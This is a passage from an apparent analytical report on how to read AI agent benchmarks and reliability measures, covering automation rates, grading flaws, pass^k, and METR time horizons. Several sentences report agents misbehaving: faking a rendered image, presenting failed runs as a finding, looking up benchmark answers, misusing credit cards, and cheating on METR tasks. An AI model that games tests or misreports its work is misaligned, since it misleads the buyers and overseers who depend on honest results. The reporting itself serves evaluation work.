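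Evaluators reportedly agreed 94.4% of the time, but because nearly all the work failed, this is weak evidence that they agreed on which deliverables were good enough. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The researchers rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted, which should catch work that passed by mistake but not good work that evaluators rejected.

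The human baseline is also demanding. It consists of one finished piece of work per project, and freelancers probably chose to sell samples they were proud of. A second freelancer with the same brief would probably fail to match the first on some projects, so a typical person might not score 100% either.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best score has risen more than sixfold since the index launched. The project counts below follow from the published percentages.

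| Published | Agent | Projects accepted, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 20 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 38 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score was given as 16.1% in the newsletter Import AI (2026) on 6 July, and as 15.8% by 29 July in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The difference seems to come from unfinished grading. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% fits 35 accepted projects out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score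 would have been 35 ÷ 240, or 14.6%, the worst case that The Decoder gives.

The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), so leaving them out probably did not distort the first figure much. The later figure fits 38 accepted projects out of 240. Perhaps the evaluators later judged the 22 missing projects and accepted three, but the Center for AI Safety does not explain the change in its announcement.

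Each figure is uncertain by much more than the 0.3 points between them. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes would imply a true rate of roughly 12% to 21%, and Manus's six successes a rate of roughly 1% to 5%. Luck in the choice of projects is therefore unlikely to explain the rise since October 2025, though it could explain the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

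The Center for AI Safety does not estimate how much of the rise came from better scaffolds, and readers cannot work it out from the results because the Center changed the models, scaffolds and budgets together. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The July agents could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The July agents also had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center found that the critic improved results but does not report by how much.

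Separating the causes would require running an old model in the July setup and a new model in the old setup. The published results allow one partial comparison. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, so a change of scaffold does not explain why Fable 5 completed 18 more projects. The change of model probably explains most of the difference, though the larger budget may have helped.

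A buyer pays for failed attempts too, so the budget also affects what the score is worth to them. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on each of the 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 accepted projects. The actual cost was probably lower, because the testers set the $150 cap so that most projects would finish below it. The buyer would also have to pay someone to find the 38 good deliverables among the 240.

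Buyers should be careful with claims that an agent can handle "a full day's work", because they assume that jobs that take people longer are harder for AI. That is often true in coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall for jobs that took people longer. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

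No score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the July result is the newest available and probably underestimates what the best agents can do now. Descriptions of the index can be even more out of date. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in a directory of benchmarks, still puts current scores in the low single digits.

### An attempt to automate a research organisation

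Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has also tested agents on its own employees' work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

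Epoch staff graded the models' work against the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, according to the paper, every one of the tasks "would be rejected or revised if a human had submitted it".

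Some of the errors would be hard for a hurried manager to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. After seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, dated 17 November, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

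These results may make agents look less useful to Epoch than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test challenging, but the remaining tasks no longer represent the whole job. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, so its 11 tasks are weak evidence of how agents would perform in an accounts department.

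### Why 65% and 16% are not rival estimates

Epoch's 65% is a share of criteria met, while the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is a share of projects accepted. A reader who overlooks this difference might conclude from the first score that agents can do most office work, or from the second that they can do very little.

Suppose a test has 20 projects with 20 criteria each, and a client accepts only work that meets all 20 criteria. One agent meets 13 criteria on every project. Another meets all 20 on 13 projects and none on the other seven. Both meet 65% of the criteria on average, but the client accepts none of the first agent's projects and 65% of the second's. So if an agent averages 65%, its acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero to 65%.

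Even that range holds only if a client's judgment can be reduced to a list. Some clients accept work with a small flaw, and others reject work that satisfies every item, as Mazeika and colleagues found with design projects. Converting Epoch's score into an automation rate would require knowing how its staff would have judged each finished task. The two tests also cover different work, and Epoch's used newer models.

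Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional tasks, reports both a pass rate and a mean score. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in the Codex scaffold, with a mean score of 42.8%. In the Ale Claw scaffold, it passed 23.0%, but its mean score was higher, at 45.8%. A vendor could truthfully call either scaffold better by choosing the measure. The pass rate is more useful to a buyer who wants finished work, and the mean score to one whose staff will complete the agent's drafts, though the mean score does not show how long the repairs would take.

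### Office agents in late 2026

Recent office tests have produced much higher scores than the Remote Labor Index. ORGWorld tests models in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a vendor's statement that its office agent "uses the latest AI" unless the vendor names the model.

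Two years earlier, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm that Xu and colleagues released in December 2024. That result is too old to describe current agents. The difference between 24% and 69.6% does not measure progress, because the two tests contain different tasks.

Agents do better still when the jobs are short and clearly specified. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, found that Fable 5.1 failed 7 of every 100 workflows across five office roles, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14. A workflow is a chain of jobs, so small error rates add up. If a model completes 98.6% of single jobs and failures are independent, it will finish 0.986⁵, or 93%, of five-job chains. Signal65 puts the figure for the hardest role, IT work, at about 90% when it includes the steps where the agent looks up information. At 10,000 single jobs a month,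 the same model would still fail about 140, and someone would have to find them.

### Graders that accept bad work

Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for people who build agent tests, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. They found that flaws in tasks and grading could overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

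Zhu and colleagues give an example from a customer-service benchmark with simulated airline requests. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. Because the grader mainly checked the final state of the records, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks without explaining any refusal. They also found coding benchmarks with so few checks that an incorrect repair could pass.

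A buyer can easily check for this fault by asking what an agent scores if it returns an empty answer every time. If that agent gets 38% and the vendor advertises 50%, the product has shown much less skill than a buyer would infer from the advertised score.

Using an AI model as the grader creates a different problem. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened both sets of files, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The team adjusted its strictness until its results for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%, and then applied it to two newer models:

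| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge mostly ranked the models in the right order, but it overstated the scores of the newer ones by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. A vendor that relied on it would have reported that GPT-5.5 was more than five times as good as the earlier agents, whereas human evaluators found it about twice as good.

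The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's limited skill with professional software. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes to detect that GPT-5.5 faked the bathroom image. Another possible cause is that the newer agents had revised their work until an AI critic approved it, and an AI judge could miss some of the same flaws as that critic. Either way, an automated grader that agreed with people on last year's agents may not grade this year's accurately.

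A grade can be correct and still not show how the agent got its result. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents more than 21,000 times on nine benchmarks and used AI to help read the logs. They found agents that had searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and agents that had misused credit cards while booking simulated flights. A grader that checks only the end result, such as the final answer or whether a flight was booked, would miss these problems.

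### Answers the model may have seen

A model's training text may include a benchmark's questions and solutions, which is called leakage or contamination. The model can then score well by reproducing those solutions, even if it can't do similar work for a customer.

New tasks are the best defence against the risk that a model has already seen a test's contents in training. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI recognised that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. A buyer checking a claim about office work could similarly test the agent on last month's cases.

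A newer, similar task can sometimes help show whether a model succeeded at the old one from memory. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest level of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online. Epoch AI's researchers then tried the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35%. Mantell and Stewart caution that the sequel's hardest level is easier, so the higher figure does not mean that the model plays better when it knows less. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model's success in the original came only from memory.

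Tests can also use unpublished work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests in which agents tackled the questions of unpublished research papers. The answers could not have leaked, and experts who had spent months on the same questions evaluated the results. However, the study covered only two papers, and the experts knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

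The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. Scale Labs says only those 230 count towards the leaderboard, but the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240. For example, 2.08% is 5 out of 240, while 5 out of 230 would be 2.17%. The ten public projects may therefore count too. Even if a model had memorised all ten, this would have added at most about four percentage points to its score, too little to explain Fable 5's 15.8%.

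### Who chose the tasks

Whoever selects the tasks strongly influences the score, even without intending to deceive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks that deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate. The paper argues that a test of the most advanced models should focus on the fields where those models will have the greatest effect, such as chip design, finance and biology. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but an estate agent would learn little from a high score.

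A vendor has more reason to choose tasks that its own product does well. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes a partner saying that the model achieves "state-of-the-art performance on our internal testing benchmark" in the coding agent Devin. The claim may well be true, but a reader who cannot see the tasks, the rival products or the scores cannot check it or tell whether the tasks resemble their own work.

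Public benchmarks also favour jobs that someone can fully describe in advance. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expected AI with better scores to be more useful, but argued that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the client's measurements are wrong and respond when the budget changes, and a high score doesn't show that an agent can do any of these things.

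### Setups and selected results

A benchmark score applies only to the combination of model, scaffold and budget that was tested. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, and disclosed that the speedup came from both a more efficient model and an update to the Codex scaffold. A company that uses Astra in its own scaffold should not expect the same gain.

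Budgets matter for the same reason. If a vendor spends $150 on every test task but sells a plan that stops at $5, customers aren't getting the agent that was tested. A vendor that reports only the model's name and a percentage leaves out much of what determined the result. The Center for AI Safety published its spending limits, time limits and scaffolds, so buyers can compare them with the terms they are offered.

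Reporting the best of many results inflates a score even when every run is genuine. An agent with a 40% chance of completing each of 50 tasks will average 40%, but if the vendor runs the whole test ten times and advertises the best run, the score will typically be around 50%. Giving the agent three attempts at each task and counting any success raises the expected score to 78% (1 − 0.6³). Counting any success might be fair for software that can check its own answers, but not for an agent that sends each answer straight to a customer.

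Scale Labs discloses a mild form of this selection. Its leaderboard shows each agent's best result, whichever scaffold produced it. For GPT-5, Scale Labs published the 1.7% score from a scaffold that used typed commands instead of the 0.8% from one that operated a graphical desktop. It aimed to measure the model's best performance, and a buyer with an ordinary setup may get worse results.

### Errors that make agents look worse

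The GPT-5 comparison also shows that a test can underrate an agent. If Mazeika and colleagues had tried only the graphical scaffold, they would have recorded half the success rate for the same model. The difference was only two projects, so the exact ratio means little, but when a sceptic cites a single poor result, the tester's setup may be the cause.

Missing tools can have the same effect. Many of the failures in October 2025 came from agents that could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design. Some of those agents could only type commands, not operate graphical programs. By July, every agent could take screenshots, click and type in a full desktop. Some of the 2025 failures may therefore have reflected missing tools rather than a lack of ability. However, GPT-5 did worse on the desktop, which shows that extra tools do not help a model that uses them badly.

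A low spending limit can stop an agent halfway through a job it would have finished. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times the usual budget for this reason. A tester who limited every model to $50 might have recorded many of Fable 5's unfinished projects as failures.

Faulty tasks lower scores too. The instructions may leave out a necessary file, or the official answer may be wrong. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent that scores 81% has completed 90% of the possible tasks. Such faults hardly mattered when the best agents scored 3%. As scores approach 100%, faulty tasks can account for most of the remaining failures, and a buyer who takes the missing points as the agent's error rate will underestimate its reliability.

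Independent reviewers can find faults that make scores too high or too low, but they need access to the tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced a programme of benchmark audits (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month it rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge four others. Epoch rates the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info", which does not mean its scores are wrong. Keeping projects private protects the index from leakage, but leaves outsiders only ten to inspect for faulty briefs or unfair grading.

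## Repeated runs and the measurement of reliability

Most benchmark scores are averages, which don't show whether a buyer can rely on an agent. An agent that completes 90% of a test's tasks might complete the same 90% every time, or it might fail a different 10% on each run. A tester has to give the agent the same tasks again to find out which.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a task on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so a failure on one doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. The chance that the agent fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the remainder:

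pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.9), it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, because the chance of eight failures is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. But the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A programmer who asks for eight drafts and tests each of them needs only one success, but a shop that wants the same refund policy applied to eight identical requests needs all eight.

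The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from repeated runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method: run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 80%. The tester then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

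### Two agents that both average 90%

Agent A completes the same 90 of 100 tasks on every run and always fails the other ten. Agent B has a 90% chance of completing each task on each run. A single run gives both a score of about 90%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

A few repeated runs will show a buyer which ten tasks Agent A fails. Retrying those tasks is useless, but if they have something in common, such as bookings in a foreign currency, the buyer can send all such cases to staff and check the rest lightly. Agent B's failures have no such pattern, so the buyer must either check everything or accept the failures. A second attempt by Agent B will usually succeed, but someone has to notice the failure first.

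If 1,000 customers each write once with requests like those in the test, each agent will fail about 100 of them. Agent A will fail the same kind of customer every time, while Agent B will treat two customers with the same complaint differently.

A vendor's average success rate doesn't show how consistently its agent succeeds at the same task. If repeated runs of a task are independent, an average of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 (the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed) from 43% to 90%. A few clean runs don't establish reliability either, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

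### Why an agent fails a task it has already done

Real agents have some of the traits of both A and B. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. It failed about 22% of the tasks on every attempt, and its results varied between attempts on about 42%.

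In a separate set of three runs per task, the same agent averaged a 57.6% success rate. If, like Agent B, it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all ten attempts on fewer than 1% of tasks. A vendor could truthfully advertise this agent as succeeding on 78%, 58% or 36% of tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then looked for the causes of the inconsistency. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so they removed that randomness from three smaller open models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. The computer's behaviour can also vary between runs. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%, but made almost no difference to Kimi 2.5's. A vendor therefore can't show that its agent is reliable just by turning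 off the model's randomness.

Ambiguous instructions mattered more. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state more explicitly what counted as success. In other trials they kept the original wording but let the agent retry up to five times, either telling it only that it had failed or also explaining what was wrong. These are the pass^3 results:

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
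|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

The gains from clearer instructions are probably larger than a buyer would get, because the researchers took the missing details from the program that graded the tasks, and a customer's email doesn't come with a grading program. A buyer can still easily test whether some of an agent's failures come from vague requests.

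The agents remained inconsistent even with clear instructions, partly because they chose a different plan each time. The researchers drew up plans from earlier runs, using the benchmark's scores to identify which had succeeded, and gave them to the agents. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's had fallen from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and then recovered to 66.2%. Newer models have overtaken all three models, so these percentages are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026, but the three causes of inconsistency are more likely to still apply.

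### Four dimensions of reliability

Running a task again under the same conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how a system copes with faults and how bad its failures are. They divide reliability into four dimensions and give each a score from 0 to 1:

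| Dimension | What the tester does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task five times | Average of three scores, for outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Rewords requests, makes tools fail, changes data formats | Success rate under each change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 and averaged |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is after each task | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and result |
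| Safety | Has an AI judge look for broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

For each task, the outcome part of the consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Over many runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.64. The other parts measure whether the agent takes the same kinds of actions in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

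Predictability depends on whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and whether that confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and states 90% confidence on every one is accurate on average and scores 0.91, but the buyer can't tell which tenth of the tasks to check. An agent that states 99% confidence when it has succeeded and 1% when it has failed scores almost 1, and staff need to check only the tasks where its confidence was low.

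In the safety score, a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in four out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety score can hide one too, so a buyer should ask for the number of serious violations.

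They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The agents looked less predictable on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

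Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately, but they were not much more consistent. On GAIA, some of the latest models were worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded.

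Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula could also explain the result, because a weak model can get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. A buyer therefore needs to see the success rate alongside the consistency score.

One objection is that better models will make a separate measure of reliability unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that testers keep writing harder ones. The objection is stronger for simple jobs. If an agent like B raises its success rate from 90% to 99%, its pass^8 rises from 43% to 92% without any work on consistency itself.

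The study covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. It tested no models released since the summer, so its finding of "an industry-wide plateau" may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The version from the ICML machine-learning conference is the one to quote, because it corrects an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency.

### Easy questions with small changes

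*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 test from Google, includes newer models. It has 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

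The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across a family of questions, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Small error rates account for most of the fall, since four independent answers with a 97% chance each would all be right 89% of the time.

The exam overstates how often these models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a buyer whose agent reads only text has less to worry about than one whose agent reads photographs of damaged parcels.

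Humanity's First Exam tests models, not agents. Each question needs a single reply, and Kelly and colleagues left out tools so the results would reflect the model alone. An agent might do better because it can enlarge a picture or count with a program. It might do worse because a long task can require many correct readings in a row.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Sellers and commentators often misread its results as the number of hours an agent can work on its own.

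As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

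Here t is the person's time, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks these results, lists the following figures from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026:

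| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

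Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The margins of error overlap, so Gemini may not be better at 80%, but a buyer who needs dependable work shouldn't choose between them by their 50% horizons.

Most buyers need a success rate above 80%. If the curve for Mythos Preview held at higher success rates, its horizon would be a little over an hour at 90% and about three and a half minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. These figures therefore only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

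A 17-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 17 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

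Horizon estimates for the strongest models are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR endorsed none of these three figures. The same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities.

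Outside analysts have found further uncertainty in METR's time horizons. METR treats the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

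The growth rate is more certain than the individual figures. METR currently estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, and ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the best models' horizons have kept growing at this rate since April, they are now three to four times as long as Mythos Preview's, or roughly 60 hours at 50% success and 11 hours at 80%. That is an extrapolation, but a sceptic who cites the April figures as today's limit is probably underestimating it by a wide margin.

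It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can mostly be scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison converts scores from another index into METR's units, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

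METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update dated 20 November, describes models' abilities in AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. One new task was to design tests of AI models. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

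### When checking and retrying help

A vendor could reply that an agent doesn't need to be reliable if something checks its work and makes it try again. This is true if the agent's failures are independent and a program can always tell whether an attempt worked. An agent that completes 60% of tasks on one attempt would then complete 99.6% within six (1 − 0.4⁶). Programmers benefit from this when they run automatic tests on every draft. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect.

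Retrying helps much less when errors are correlated, as Agent A's are. GPT-5 averaged 57.6% in the computer-use study. If its failures had been independent, up to five retries would have raised its success rate above 99%, but the rate rose only to 64.5%. When the agent also received an explanation of what had gone wrong, it reached 73.0%, so new information helped more than extra attempts. Both methods relied on the benchmark's grading to detect failures, and a working business doesn't have that grading.

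A second AI model can check an agent's work, but it may accept bad output, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did.

Retries cannot fix errors that the checker misses. Suppose Agent B makes 1,000 first attempts, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker accepts all the correct work but catches only 80 of the errors. Of the 920 results it accepts, 20, or 2.2%, are wrong. The agent then retries the 80 rejected results and, at the same rates, 2.2% of the results accepted in each later round will also be wrong. Only a better checker or a better agent would reduce that share. Some of the costliest mistakes are also easy to miss. In the τ-bench tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which can look like a normal completed transaction.

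Checking afterwards is also too late if the agent has already deleted a database or sent money to a fraudster. Retrying can add to the damage. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a robust agent that repeats a web search after the connection fails, which does almost no harm. But if a payment system sends the money and its confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again may pay the customer twice.

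Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. A shop could hold every refund until an employee approves it, but the employee's time is then part of the agent's cost. The shop would also be using the agent at the "approver" level of Feng and colleagues' scale, even if the vendor had sold it as fully autonomous.

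## Studies of agents in everyday use

In a test, the tester chooses the agent's tasks in advance and usually gives it no help. In everyday use, people choose which tasks to hand over and when to step in, and after a failure they decide whether to fix the problem, try again or give up. Researchers study everyday use through logs (automatic records of what the agent and its user did), surveys, and experiments with people doing their own work.

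### What Anthropic's logs record

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can follow whole sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. It sees less of the agents that other companies build on its models, because it cannot reliably link one tool call to the next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses both sources. For Claude Code, it gives three measures of autonomy:

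| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Time from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts | Median about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 |
| Automatic approval | Share of sessions in which every action runs without the user's approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
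| Interruptions | Share of turns that the user stops | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, around 9% for experienced users |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that such an agent "works for 45 minutes on its own", although only one turn in 1,000 lasts that long.

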